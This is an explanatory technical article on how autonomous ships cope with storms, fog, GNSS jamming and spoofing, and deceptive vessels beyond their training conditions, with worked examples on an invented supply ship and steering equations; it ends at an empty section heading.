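# Autonomous ships in conditions they were not trained for: adaptation without retraining and how to assure it

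## Autonomous ships and the conditions they are trained for

An autonomous ship performs some or all of its navigation and control functions without human action. The term covers both a passenger ferry whose captain watches a screen while software steers and a naval vessel with nobody aboard. A ship is fully autonomous only if its operators expect no person to step in. Interest in such ships comes largely from a shortage of seafarers. The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) reports that most crew members in Japanese coastal shipping are now in their 50s. It also attributes roughly 80 percent of maritime accidents to human error, but that figure leaves out the accidents people prevented, so it cannot by itself show that software would do better.

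Some of the software on autonomous ships uses learned models, functions whose internal values are fitted to data rather than set by a programmer. A learned model is most dependable in situations that resemble its training data. Storms, jammed satellite signals and hostile vessels may not resemble that data, and a ship can meet all of these days away from the engineers who could retrain its models. The problem is how the ship can change its behaviour at sea, and how anyone can tell whether the change is safe.

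### From sensors to rudder

An autonomous ship's software works in stages, starting with data from cameras, radar, a compass, a receiver for satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes GPS) and a receiver for AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course. Perception turns this data into a list of surrounding objects with their bearings, distances and speeds. Positioning estimates the ship's own position and motion. The decision stage uses both, along with the chart and the planned route, to pick a course and speed that avoid collision and grounding and comply with the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Control converts that course and speed into rudder angles and engine power, and keeps correcting as wind and waves push the hull. Errors in one stage carry through to later ones, so if the position estimate is wrong, the decision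 stage will plan a route from the wrong place.

Autonomous ships use learned models mostly in the early stages of navigation, where the system interprets sensor data. The Japanese shipping company NYK has ordered a car carrier with an autonomous navigation system, and NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) describes the stages: AI image recognition works alongside automatic analysis of radar targets, then the system displays collision risks, plans an avoiding course and manoeuvres the ship. It uses the word "AI" only for the image recognition. Similarly, when the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the defence company Anduril demonstrated an autonomous vessel to the US Navy off California, they advertised "AI-enabled sensor fusion", which merges data from several sensors into one picture, according to The Maritime Executive's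 *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. These descriptions are weak evidence about the later stages, since companies seldom specify the algorithms they use.

The pattern makes sense because nobody can write out by hand the rule that separates a small fishing boat from a wave crest in a camera image, whereas collision risk between two tracked ships can be calculated with geometry. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity. If both ships hold course and speed, they come closest after t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|² seconds, at a distance of |**r** + t**v**|. For a ship 3,000 m ahead and 300 m to one side, closing at 12 m/s along the line of travel (invented numbers), this gives 250 seconds and 300 m. An inspector can read code for this calculation and check it by hand. Positioning and steering also traditionally use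 conventional code, which often includes a ship model, a set of equations that predict how the ship responds to its rudder and thrusters and to wind and waves. If developers replace these equations or the collision-avoidance rules with learned functions, the difficulty with unfamiliar conditions extends to those parts of the system too.

Different firms may build different links. For the Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, three manufacturers each developed their own collision-avoidance function and refined them by comparing them, according to Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry*. Hull control combined newly developed functions with commercial equipment, and a fourth firm supplied the connection to shore. An engineer who wants to make one link adapt therefore has to consider how the next link, which may be another company's product, will respond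 to the altered output.

### How much supervision remains in late 2026

The ferry belongs to MEGURI2040, a programme that The Nippon Foundation launched in 2020 to have half of Japan's domestic shipping navigate autonomously by 2040. The programme's other ships are the container ships *Genbu* and *Mikage* and the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries trucks of farm produce. All four had passed the transport ministry's inspection as autonomous vessels by 25 March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The Foundation rates them at "Level 4", a car-industry term for navigation without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. *Genbu*, which is 134.9 metres long and the only one of the four designed for autonomy from the start, has carried cargo between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January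 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026).

These ships still have crews aboard, although the bridge may be empty. According to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026), the ferry's crew monitor each trip and respond in emergencies, but at a demonstration in December 2025 the captain touched no controls while the ferry steered around vessels that the organisers had put in its way. Satoru Kuwahara, the project's director, says in his interview with NYK that the system can run a ship without people aboard when conditions permit, but that its designers did not intend it for hands-off operation all year round. People step in when traffic is dense, when the risk of collision rises or when the system becomes unstable.

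Japan's inspection scheme rests on the same assumption. After a first inspection, people must take part in every task of the autonomous navigation system. After a second, which gives full approval, the ship may sail with its crew but without the developers aboard. Two shore centres also monitor the four ships by satellite, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*.

The *Hokuren Maru No. 2* sails a route with many fishing boats, rough weather and fog. In its first tests, in October 2023, its autonomous navigation system reached an average operational rate of 96 percent, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026). If that rate means the share of time the system was in use, the crew navigated for about one hour in twenty-five. It would be more useful to know what was happening during those hours, which may well have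 been the difficult ones. The developers have worked on the system since these tests.

Norway's all-electric *Marit* was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, but while she awaited final approval she still carried two people who could take control. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, written after a demonstration in the fjord in the early summer of 2026, describes this arrangement. Three Norwegian ships already sail without a chief engineer aboard, because one engineer oversees all three from a remote operations centre, the shore station from which people supervise or control ships. The next aim is to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain.

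The US Navy has gone further in removing crews from its ships. In April 2026 it had at least four medium uncrewed surface vessels and expected to have more than 30 in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific*. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that one of them, *Seahawk*, sailed that autumn with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and was the first uncrewed vessel of its size to deploy with a carrier group. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* notes that the Navy did not name the vessel or disclose its payload. The builder, Leidos, however, identifies it as *Seahawk*.

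People can still be in charge of a ship that has no crew aboard. The carrier's personnel operated *Seahawk* during an exercise near Hawaii earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*. Leidos says that a sister vessel, *Sea Hunter*, travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* relays this claim but does not give the number of human interventions, so the distance shows the ship's endurance but is weak evidence of how independently it sailed.

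Few ships, if any, are therefore fully autonomous in the strict sense. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, agrees that crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) adds that a human master keeps overall responsibility, even from ashore. On most of these ships, a person takes over when conditions are unfamiliar. If nobody is aboard and the link to shore may fail, the ship must be able to handle those conditions itself.

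### An example ship

An invented example illustrates the problem. A 60-metre uncrewed supply ship cruises at 6 m/s, a little under 12 knots. Its developers trained its models, and the authorities approved its autonomous navigation, for waves up to 2.5 m, visibility above 2 nautical miles, working GNSS and a working link to a remote operations centre. All numbers about this ship, here and later, are invented.

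The visibility limit of two nautical miles (3,704 m) determines how much time the ship has to react. At 6 m/s, the ship covers that distance in about ten minutes. If another vessel approaches head-on at the same speed, the two close at 12 m/s and meet in about five minutes. The ship has to detect the other vessel, choose a manoeuvre and turn within that time, with nobody aboard to take the wheel.

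### Approved conditions and trained conditions

The example ship's four limits form an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which one autonomous function, here navigation, is designed to work. IMO adopted a definition of the ODD in May 2026 with its code for autonomous ships. The definition, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), includes the state of the equipment as well as weather and geography, so a broken radar can take a function out of its ODD even in good weather.

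The operational envelope applies to the whole ship. It describes the ship's capabilities and limits and contains the ODDs of the separate functions. It also covers the ship's configuration, the changes from one state to another, and the division of tasks between people and machines, which belong to no single function. Lloyd's Register, a society that classifies and certifies ships, makes the same distinction between envelope and ODD in research with the University of Warwick. If ice covers the example ship's forward camera, the image-recognition function has left its own ODD. If the envelope allows the ship to continue on its radar and remaining cameras, the ship is still inside its envelope, in what the code calls a degraded state. The ship must enter a fallback state, a reduced mode that its designers defined in advance, only when it cannot stay inside the envelope.

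A third term, the training distribution, refers to the range and frequency of situations in the data or simulations a model learned from. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training distribution in a way that may make the model's outputs unreliable. Models often cope with some novelty, but nobody knows beforehand how much. An ODD is a list of limits that a ship is either inside or outside, whereas being OOD is a matter of degree and depends on the particular model.

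A ship can be within its ODD but outside the conditions it was trained for, or the reverse. If the example ship meets a tug towing a barge on a 400-metre line, in 1 m waves and 8 nautical miles of visibility, with GNSS and the shore link working, every condition in the ODD holds. But the training images contained only ships sailing singly, so the perception model identifies the tug and barge as two separate vessels with open water between them. The planner, working as intended, then sends the ship through the gap and onto the towline.

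If the shore link fails on a calm, clear afternoon, the ship is immediately outside its ODD. But every camera image and radar echo is still of a kind common in the training data, and the perception model is as reliable as it was before the failure. An alarm from the ODD check would be correct, but it would give no information about the model's reliability.

Closing the gap by collecting training data from all over the ODD would be difficult because there are so many combinations of conditions. Dividing six conditions (wave height, wave direction, visibility, light, traffic density and type of vessel) into five bands each gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A data set can contain every band of every condition and still have few or no examples of thousands of combinations. The bands also don't include a tug with a tow. Under IMO's code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is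 within its ODD. For the example ship, this means comparing a few measurements with their limits, which would not have detected the towline.

### What may change at sea

Adaptation without retraining means that the ship changes its behaviour at sea without a new training and approval cycle ashore. The term covers very different kinds of adaptation, depending on how much of the software may change during the voyage.

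| Permitted change | Example on the invented ship | What testers can examine before departure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The autopilot applies more rudder in a crosswind, by its usual rule | The exact software that will run |
| A choice among approved modes | GNSS fails; the ship slows and fixes its position by radar and chart | Each mode, and each switch between modes |
| A few parameters | The value for rudder effectiveness in the ship model drops from 1.0 to 0.8 | The code and the permitted range of values |
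| A learned model | A network that predicts the ship's motion updates itself from the last hour's data | The starting network and the learning procedure |

A ship whose control rule may not change can still behave differently in different weather, because the rule gives different outputs for different inputs. Its safety depends on the range of conditions in which the rule works and on what happens outside that range. Letting the ship choose among several fixed modes extends the range but gives testers more to check, since four modes allow twelve possible switches from one to another. Leidos reported that *Seahawk* reached its waypoints without GPS and then resumed using GPS while staying on course. This would be consistent with switching between fixed modes, though ExecutiveBiz does not mention what replaced the satellite fix.

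Parameters take more work to check. Three parameters, tried at ten values each, give 1,000 combinations, which a simulator can run through. A small network with 10,000 internal values has too many combinations to test this way. The distinction between adjusting parameters and adjusting a network is not sharp, because a designer can freeze most of a network and let the ship adjust only its last few coefficients. It matters more how many values can change and whether someone set bounds on them before departure.

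Updating a learned model at sea fits the definition of adaptation without retraining because no retraining takes place ashore, but the model is still being trained, since its internal values change to fit new data. No engineer inspects those data and nobody repeats the acceptance tests, so after an hour the ship is running a model that no authority has examined. The model's training distribution now also includes whatever the sensors recorded during that hour. If an adversary was spoofing GNSS at the time, replacing the true signal with a false one, the model has learned to fit the false positions too.

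## Listing what bad weather and contested waters change

To make the example ship adapt, an engineer first needs a list of the conditions it might meet. Entries such as "storm" or "jamming" are too coarse, because a single storm weakens the radar, blurs the cameras and changes how the hull responds to the rudder, and each of these effects needs its own remedy. For each condition, the engineer has to find out what changes, which component relied on it staying the same, whether the ship can measure the change, and how the ship can respond.

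### Four kinds of change

Researchers who study learned models have a vocabulary for such changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a covariate shift alters the inputs that reach a model, for instance because conditions around it have changed, while a semantic shift alters the distribution of the correct labels. These terms suit software that sorts images into classes. A ship also has a hull whose behaviour can change, and it may have enemies, so a different division is more useful here:

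- Degraded inputs. The surroundings are familiar but the sensors deliver poorer data about them, as when fog hides an ordinary cargo ship.
- Altered ship response. The sensors may work perfectly, but the same rudder angle turns the ship less than its ship model predicts.
- Objects or events with unfamiliar meaning. The data are clear and the model has no suitable category for them, as with the tug and its barge.
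- An opponent who picks the situation. It may involve any of the other changes, but somebody has chosen it because the ship handles it badly.

A better camera helps in fog but doesn't help with the towline, which the old camera already showed clearly. Correcting the ship model helps if ice has made the hull heavier, but not if someone is sending the ship false position data.

### Radar and cameras in bad weather

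A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. Waves also reflect the pulses, and their echoes, called sea clutter, grow stronger as the sea gets rougher. Radar software typically keeps only echoes that are stronger than their surroundings by a set margin, so when clutter rises, weak echoes fall below the threshold. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026) describes targets with weak echoes as severely obscured in strong clutter. It also notes that recordings of clutter alone are much easier to collect than labelled target echoes, which suggests that a learned detector may have been trained on plenty of rough sea but few small boats. Wooden boats are especially difficult to detect because radar can miss small or non-metallic objects, as *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) points out.

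Rain produces its own radar echoes and weakens the pulse on the way out and back, to a degree that depends on the wavelength. Ships commonly use X-band radar (8–12 GHz) and S-band radar (2–4 GHz), and the longer S-band waves get through bad weather better. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* that S-band gives a coarser picture, separating objects 1 to 2.3 degrees apart, against 0.5 to 1 degree for X-band. At the example ship's visibility limit of 2 nautical miles, 2.3 degrees is about 149 m, so two fishing boats 100 m apart could merge into one echo. Switching to S-band in heavy rain is sensible, but the planner then has to allow for the lower resolution.

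Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (Feng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard relation, in which a fraction e^(−σd) of the contrast remains at distance d. Visibility V is the distance at which 2 percent remains, so σ = 3.912/V. When visibility is at the example ship's limit of 3,704 m, a vessel 1,852 m away keeps about 14 percent of its contrast. If visibility halves, it keeps 2 percent.

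Spray on a camera lens blocks part of the picture, and low sun causes glare and reflections off the water. Thermal cameras work at night, but heavy rain and hot backgrounds interfere with them, according to Liu and colleagues, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, suffers from rain, snow, haze and reflections from the surface. Ocean News' *Fully Autonomous Surface Vessels*, by an author whose company operates uncrewed vessels, argues that radar should never be the only sensor because high seas worsen its weaknesses. It also lists heavy rain, fog and high seas among the conditions in which cameras fail. A ship with both radar and cameras therefore has less redundancy in a storm than its equipment list suggests.

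### How much perception loses

Feng and colleagues measured how haze affects ship detection in 12,312 simulated images. Their main score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed and false detections. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Visibility in the simulated images | mAP50 |
|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 0.695 |
| 2,000 m | 0.587 |
| 1,000 m | 0.466 |
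| 800 m | 0.424 |
| 500 m | 0.156 |
| 300 m | 0.078 |

The detector's scores fall gradually as visibility drops to 800 m, then steeply below that. Because the detector was trained on real images taken around Singapore, the artificial look of the test images may have caused some of its errors, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute scores. At 800 m visibility, the example ship has little time to compensate, because a vessel that appears at that distance with a closing speed of 12 m/s is 67 seconds away.

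Software that removes haze from images can recover part of the loss. At 800 m, the best of six such programs raised the score from 0.424 to 0.588, about what the detector achieved on unprocessed images at 2,000 m. Another program raised it only to 0.444. Feng and colleagues suggest that traffic authorities could relax restrictions because of such gains. That seems premature, since the haze was simulated and the score is an average over all vessels.

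An average detection score doesn't show which vessels a detector misses. *YOLO-SEA* reports more false detections in thin haze and more missed small ships in thick haze. In low light, the detector in *Multi-Type Ship Detection in Complex Marine Backgrounds Using an Enhanced YOLO-Based Network* still found large cargo ships with high confidence, but its confidence fell for small boats. The example ship could therefore score fairly well on average while missing the small boats that radar is also most likely to miss.

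Combining camera and radar improves ship detection in fog. *Dynamic Object Detection in Maritime Navigation Scenarios Based on Vision–Radar Fusion* describes tests on 3,848 real images from the Yangtze, a lake in Wuhan and the sea off Weihai, each paired with radar data. In fog, using both sensors improved precision (the share of detections that were real ships) by about 33 percent over the camera alone, and recall (the share of real ships detected) by about 31 percent. The gains over radar alone were only about 1 and 9 percent, so most of the performance in fog came from the radar. The developers split the images at random between training and testing, which can put near-identical frames in both sets and make results look better than they would be on a new voyage.

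A combined model can also come to depend on every sensor. *RVFNet*, a model for small uncrewed craft, scored 79.0 percent on mAP50 with camera and radar on a data set from rivers, lakes and canals. With the radar input blanked, it scored 62.1 percent, and with the camera input blanked, it detected nothing. A version built without radar scored only 0.6 points lower than the full model. The experiments used different training procedures, so the comparison is rough, but blanking the radar lowered the score far more than building the model without it. This is a reason for the example ship to carry a separate camera-only model and switch to it if the radar fails.

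The ship cannot calculate any of these scores at sea because they require the right answers. It can read the model's confidence, the probability that the model attaches to its own output, but this is a poor substitute. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used X-band radar recordings made off Yantai in November 2022 in sea states 2 to 5, with waves from about 0.1 to 4 m. Eight detectors were each trained on a single recording of about a minute and tested on the 70 others. As the clutter changed, detectors often remained confident while making errors. When the task was to tell targets from clutter, error rates estimated from average confidence were off by about 32 percentage points on average, with high-error and low-error cases weighted equally.

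Zang and colleagues' own method compares the detector's outputs with the proportions of clutter and targets in its training data, and treats a mismatch as a sign of error. It was off by 2 to 4 points. However, all the recordings came from one radar on one stretch of coast, with the same two steel buoys in view. A ship that leaves an empty sea for a fishing ground will detect more targets because more are there, and the method could mistake this for a failing detector. Zang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may miss errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged.

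### How weather changes the ship's response

Bad weather can also make a ship harder to steer, even if every sensor works. A rudder's sideways force grows with the square of the speed of the water flowing past it, so a ship that slows from 6 to 3 m/s keeps only a quarter of its rudder force, apart from what the propeller's wash provides. The usual advice to slow down in difficulty therefore has a limit, because below some speed the ship can no longer hold its heading against wind and waves.

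Following seas, which overtake the ship, reduce the flow past the rudder without changing the ship's speed. At a wave's crest, the surface water moves forward at πH/T, where H is the wave's height and T its period. For a 4 m wave with a period of 8 seconds (invented values), that is about 1.6 m/s. The water then passes the example ship's rudder at 4.4 m/s instead of 6, leaving a little over half the usual force. Propeller wash and the weaker water motion below the surface reduce the loss, but it gets worse if the stern lifts the rudder partly out of the water. Such a wave is about 100 m long and travels at about 12.5 m/s, so a crest passes the ship every 15 seconds and each spell of weak steering lasts several seconds. If the stern swings during one of them, the ship may broach, turning uncontrollably until it lies sideways to the waves. Its motion sensors will show the heading errors growing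 before that happens, and a change of course or speed can stop the growth.

Spray freezes on the deck and masts, and the ice adds weight high up, which makes the ship less stable. The ship can detect this from its rolling. The natural roll period is roughly 2πk/√(g·GM), where k describes how the weight is spread across the hull, g is gravity and GM is a standard measure of stability. Suppose the example ship displaces 1,500 tonnes, with its centre of gravity 5 m above the keel and a GM of 0.8 m. Thirty tonnes of ice at a height of 12 m raise the centre of gravity by about 14 cm. GM falls to about 0.66 m and the roll period lengthens by about 10 percent. A longer roll period is a useful but ambiguous sign of ice, since shifting cargo or water in a tank can have the same effect.

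Stopping distance may grow when wind and waves push from behind, or when the stern lifts and the propeller draws in air and loses thrust. Unlike a lengthening roll period, this change gives little warning, because the ship can measure its stopping distance only by stopping. Until then it has only the ship model's prediction, which may be for calmer water. A bad enough list or roll can also stop the engines of an ordinary cargo ship, according to a contributor to the mariners' forum thread *Seakeeping for Autonomous Ship in Heavy Weather*. A forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the ship's designers can check the claim against the engine maker's limits.

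### What the US Navy has published about rough seas

*Stormy seas* (Valenti, 2024) reports figures presented by Captain Scot Searles, who managed the US Navy's uncrewed maritime programmes, from an exercise that ended in January 2024. Four prototype vessels covered 46,651 nautical miles with crews aboard to monitor them. The crews intervened 157 times, or once every 28 hours. More than two-thirds of these interventions were for reasons unrelated to autonomy, such as problems with encryption equipment or the operators' convenience.

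That left 48 interventions. Seventeen concerned sensing and perception, which Searles described as highly dependent on weather, and weather events directly caused three more. The categories in Valenti's account add up to only 34, so 14 interventions are unexplained. The overall rate implies that the vessels ran for about 4,400 hours, with a sensing intervention about every 11 days of operation. The figures are not broken down by sea state, so the rate in rough water could be much higher.

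Searles thought human captains could be over-cautious. Valenti disagrees, arguing that bad weather is part of the job and that crews were right to act. She adds that many industry experts thought navigation software was still poor at telling whitecaps from obstacles, and that most expected autonomous ships to stay in conditions below sea state 4, which begins when waves exceed 1.25 m. The experts' views are more than two years old, and the software has probably improved since.

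The Navy wants its hulls to endure much more than this. The Office of Naval Research's *ONR - Large USV Requirements* specifies a large uncrewed vessel that can operate its payloads in sea state 5, with waves up to about 4 m, and survive sea state 7, with waves up to about 9 m. These requirements concern stability and survival, so meeting them would not show whether the cameras can find a fishing boat in the same sea. Simulated tests may not show this either. The "severe" case in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) has waves of 1.5 m, well within the example ship's limit.

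### Jammed and false signals in 2026

In contested waters, signals may fail because someone interferes with them. Jamming blocks the GNSS signal and is usually easy to notice because the receiver loses its fix. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps reporting a position, though a false one. A small false drift can be mistaken for a current, and at 0.2 m/s the error reaches 720 m after an hour.

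Both can also corrupt AIS, because a ship broadcasts the position from its GNSS receiver. A neighbouring ship with a spoofed receiver therefore broadcasts a false position without meaning to. Others may broadcast false data deliberately or switch AIS off. As Sharma (2026) explains in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, switching AIS off removes the easiest public means of identifying a ship but leaves the ship exposed to radar and satellites. Some crews do it for their own security, so the example ship should not assume that a silent vessel is hostile.

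Interference with ships' navigation in and around the Strait of Hormuz has been extensive in 2026. Analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence counted at least 1,000 civilian ships with navigation trouble since 28 February, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. On 10 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats in the region, reported more than 600 GNSS disruptions in 24 hours. An expert from the research body Satellite Applications Catapult told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the strait in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). These counts cannot show a trend because the first is of ships over a longer period, the second is of disruptions, and the third is of ships per day.

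The interference has made ships appear to be where they are not. *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* (Jacobs) relays an analyst's account of hundreds of ships appearing on a tracking map in near-perfect circles, some of them on land. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March, vessels off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the strait. The tracking service MarineTraffic concluded that these movements were false partly because they did not match the ships' reported headings. An autonomous ship can make a similar comparison on board if its compass works independently of GNSS.

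Responsibility for the interference is much less certain. The National describes Iran as the suspected main instigator. The Insider attributes the disruption to coastal states, possibly including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Jacobs reports that no state had acknowledged responsibility and that American forces probably use similar equipment to protect their bases and ships. The source of the interference makes little difference to the ship's software, but it matters to the people planning the route, because interference used to protect a base may stay in one place, while interference aimed at shipping may follow the traffic.

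GNSS interference also happens outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an episode involving seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach late on 29 January 2026. The Baltic was also named as an affected region at the British hearing. A ship whose route avoids conflict therefore still needs a response to lost or false GNSS.

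Several systems can fail together. Schuler reports that the European Union's maritime security centre for the Indian Ocean warned in March that disruptions around Hormuz had also affected communications and radar, and advised ships to rely more on radar and visual navigation. An uncrewed ship may lose its shore link as well. It detects the loss within seconds but cannot easily tell whether a broken antenna, heavy rain or jamming caused it, and the right response may depend on the cause. The ship might wait for repair advice over a backup link after an equipment fault, but it does better to leave if the area is jammed.

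### Vessels and inputs meant to deceive

An opponent can also mislead the ship without interfering with its signals. The COLREGs oblige a power-driven vessel to give way to another that crosses from its starboard side. If the example ship always complies in the same way, people in small boats can exploit this to divert or stop it. Even with accurate sensor readings and correct manoeuvres, the decision stage relies on a false assumption that the other vessels are trying to get somewhere and would rather avoid a collision. A single encounter looks like ordinary traffic, so the ship can detect the pattern only over several encounters, and by then it may already be where the opponent wants it.

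Perception has a similar weakness. People can craft an object's appearance so that a model misses it, detects something that is not there or assigns it to the wrong class, and the model's confidence score may still be high. Simple disguise can have the same effect. One possible check is whether a vessel moves like the type it appears to be, and *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates this check against disguised uncrewed vessels. For example, a vessel that the camera model classifies as a fishing boat is suspicious if it holds 30 knots. The check fails if an opponent makes the vessel move like a fishing boat until it is close.

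### Why weather has a probability and an opponent's choice does not

Engineers can estimate the probability of bad weather from records. Suppose that 20 years of hourly measurements on the example ship's route, 175,200 in all, include 5,256 hours with waves above 2.5 m. The ship would then be outside its wave limit 3 percent of the time, or an average of about seven hours in a ten-day voyage. But storms come in certain seasons and last for days, so most voyages may have no such hours and a few may have 40. The weather will not change in response if developers improve the ship's design, for example its radar.

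Unlike the weather, an opponent's behaviour depends on the ship's design. Suppose that a ship can meet 1,000 equally likely situations and always fails in exactly one of them. It fails in 0.1 percent of cases if chance decides which situation arises, but every time if an opponent discovers the weak one and can create it. In general, let p(c) be the probability of condition c and f(c) the probability that the ship fails in it. For weather, the overall risk is the sum of p(c)f(c) over all conditions. For a capable and informed opponent, it approaches the largest f(c) among the conditions that the opponent can create. Past records do not supply p(c) for an opponent, because they describe what opponents did to other ships with other weaknesses.

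A planner can treat jamming that covers a whole strait much like local weather, using counts such as 970 ships a day as frequencies, because such jamming is not aimed at any ship's particular weakness. This works only while the conditions behind the jamming last, and a political decision can end them overnight. Around Hormuz, the counts from before 28 February would have been a poor guide to March. For interference or deception directed at the ship itself, it makes more sense to ask what an opponent could do, with what equipment and from how far away, and then to examine the worst result.

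### The conditions for the example ship

The table applies all this to the example ship. The ship's hypothetical equipment includes X-band and S-band radar, several cameras, a visibility sensor, a compass, motion sensors and a log, which measures speed through the water.

| Condition | Kind of change | Assumption that fails | Can the ship measure the change? | Available response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
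| Sea clutter | Degraded input | Radar: a boat's echo exceeds the echoes of the waves | Wave height, yes; missed boats, no | Slow down within steering limits; rely more on cameras |
| Heavy rain | Degraded input | Radar: pulses return at their usual strength | Yes, from the rain's own echoes | Switch to S-band; allow for merged echoes |
| Fog | Degraded input | Image recognition: vessels contrast with the background | Yes, with the visibility sensor | Slow down; rely on radar |
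| Spray or ice on a lens | Degraded input | Image recognition: the view is clear | Usually, by comparing cameras | Wash or heat the lens; use other cameras |
| Ice on the deck | Altered response | Ship model: weight and stability are as at departure | Partly, from a longer roll period | Change course or speed to reduce spray; leave the cold area |
| Following seas | Altered response | Control: rudder force follows from the ship's speed | Yes, from growing heading errors | Change course or speed |
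| Loss of rudder effect | Altered response | Ship model: a given rudder angle produces a known turn | Yes, by comparing predicted and actual turns | Correct the model within limits; leave more room |
| Longer stopping distance | Altered response | Decision stage: the ship can stop in the planned distance | Only by stopping | Assume a longer distance in advance |
| Tug with a tow | Unfamiliar meaning | Perception: separate hulls are separate vessels | Often not | Keep well clear of vessels moving in step; ask the shore |
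| GNSS jamming | Degraded input, sometimes chosen by an opponent | Positioning: a satellite fix is available | Yes | Fix position by radar and chart; slow down |
| GNSS spoofing | Opponent's choice | Positioning: the signal is genuine | Partly, by comparison with radar, compass and log | Ignore GNSS until other sources agree with it |
| False or missing AIS | Unfamiliar meaning or opponent's choice | Decision stage: reported positions are true and complete | Partly, by comparison with radar | Treat AIS as unconfirmed |
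| Lost shore link | Degraded input, sometimes chosen by an opponent | Whole ship: a person can step in | Yes, but not the cause | Try the backup link; follow the plan made for this case |
| Deceptive manoeuvres | Opponent's choice | Decision stage: other vessels want to avoid collision | Only over several encounters | Keep a greater distance; alert the shore |
| Inputs crafted to mislead | Opponent's choice | Perception: appearance indicates the type of vessel | Unreliably | Compare with radar and motion; avoid the object whatever its class |

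Each row of the table covers one condition, but the responses can conflict when conditions coincide. Radar is all or part of the remedy for fog, jamming, spoofing, false AIS and misleading appearances. All five remedies weaken in rough water with heavy rain, or where somebody interferes with radar as well as GNSS. The engineer therefore has to check the conditions again in pairs, starting with those that share a remedy.

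## Adapting steering and propulsion control at sea

Ice, following seas and damage can change how a ship responds to its rudder and engines, and the control stage may have only seconds to adjust. Engineers have three broad choices. A fixed controller applies one rule, designed in advance for a wide range of conditions. Classical adaptive control keeps the form of the rule but re-estimates some of its numbers during the voyage. The most ambitious approach updates a learned model of the ship, usually a neural network, and computes commands from it. Steering shows the differences well because one short equation describes most of it.

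### The steering equation

The Nomoto equation, a standard simplified model of steering, relates a ship's turn rate r to its rudder angle δ:

T·dr/dt + r = K·δ + b

The time constant T describes how slowly the ship takes up a new turn rate. The rudder effect, K, is the steady turn rate per radian of rudder. The wind's turning effect, b, is the turn rate the wind would cause with the rudder amidships. A ship that holds its course has r = 0 and dr/dt = 0, so it needs a rudder angle of δ = −b/K.

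Suppose the example ship has K = 0.05 per second and meets a wind with b = 0.02 rad/s, so it needs 0.4 rad (23°) of rudder to counter the wind. If damage halves K, it needs 0.8 rad (46°), but the rudder turns only to 35° (0.61 rad). With the rudder hard over, the ship still turns at 0.02 − 0.025 × 0.61 = 0.0047 rad/s, about 16° a minute.

Better estimation cannot prevent this. A controller that knows K exactly can calculate the rudder angle it needs, but it cannot restore the lost rudder force. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning. In this wind the ship can hold course only while K stays above 0.02/0.61 = 0.033 per second, about two-thirds of its normal value. Below that, the ship has to speed up or turn to a heading where the wind affects it less. Because rudder force rises with the square of speed, the damaged ship could just hold course at about 6.9 m/s instead of 6. That would take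 roughly 50 percent more engine power, if power grows with the cube of speed, and would leave no spare rudder angle to counter gusts.

An engine fault can cause the same loss of steering. If it halves the thrust, and drag grows with the square of speed, the ship slows from 6 to about 4.2 m/s. The rudder then produces half its former force, so the angle needed in the same wind again doubles from 23° to 46°, even though the rudder is undamaged. A drop in speed on the ship's log distinguishes this fault from rudder damage.

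### Estimating K and b during the voyage

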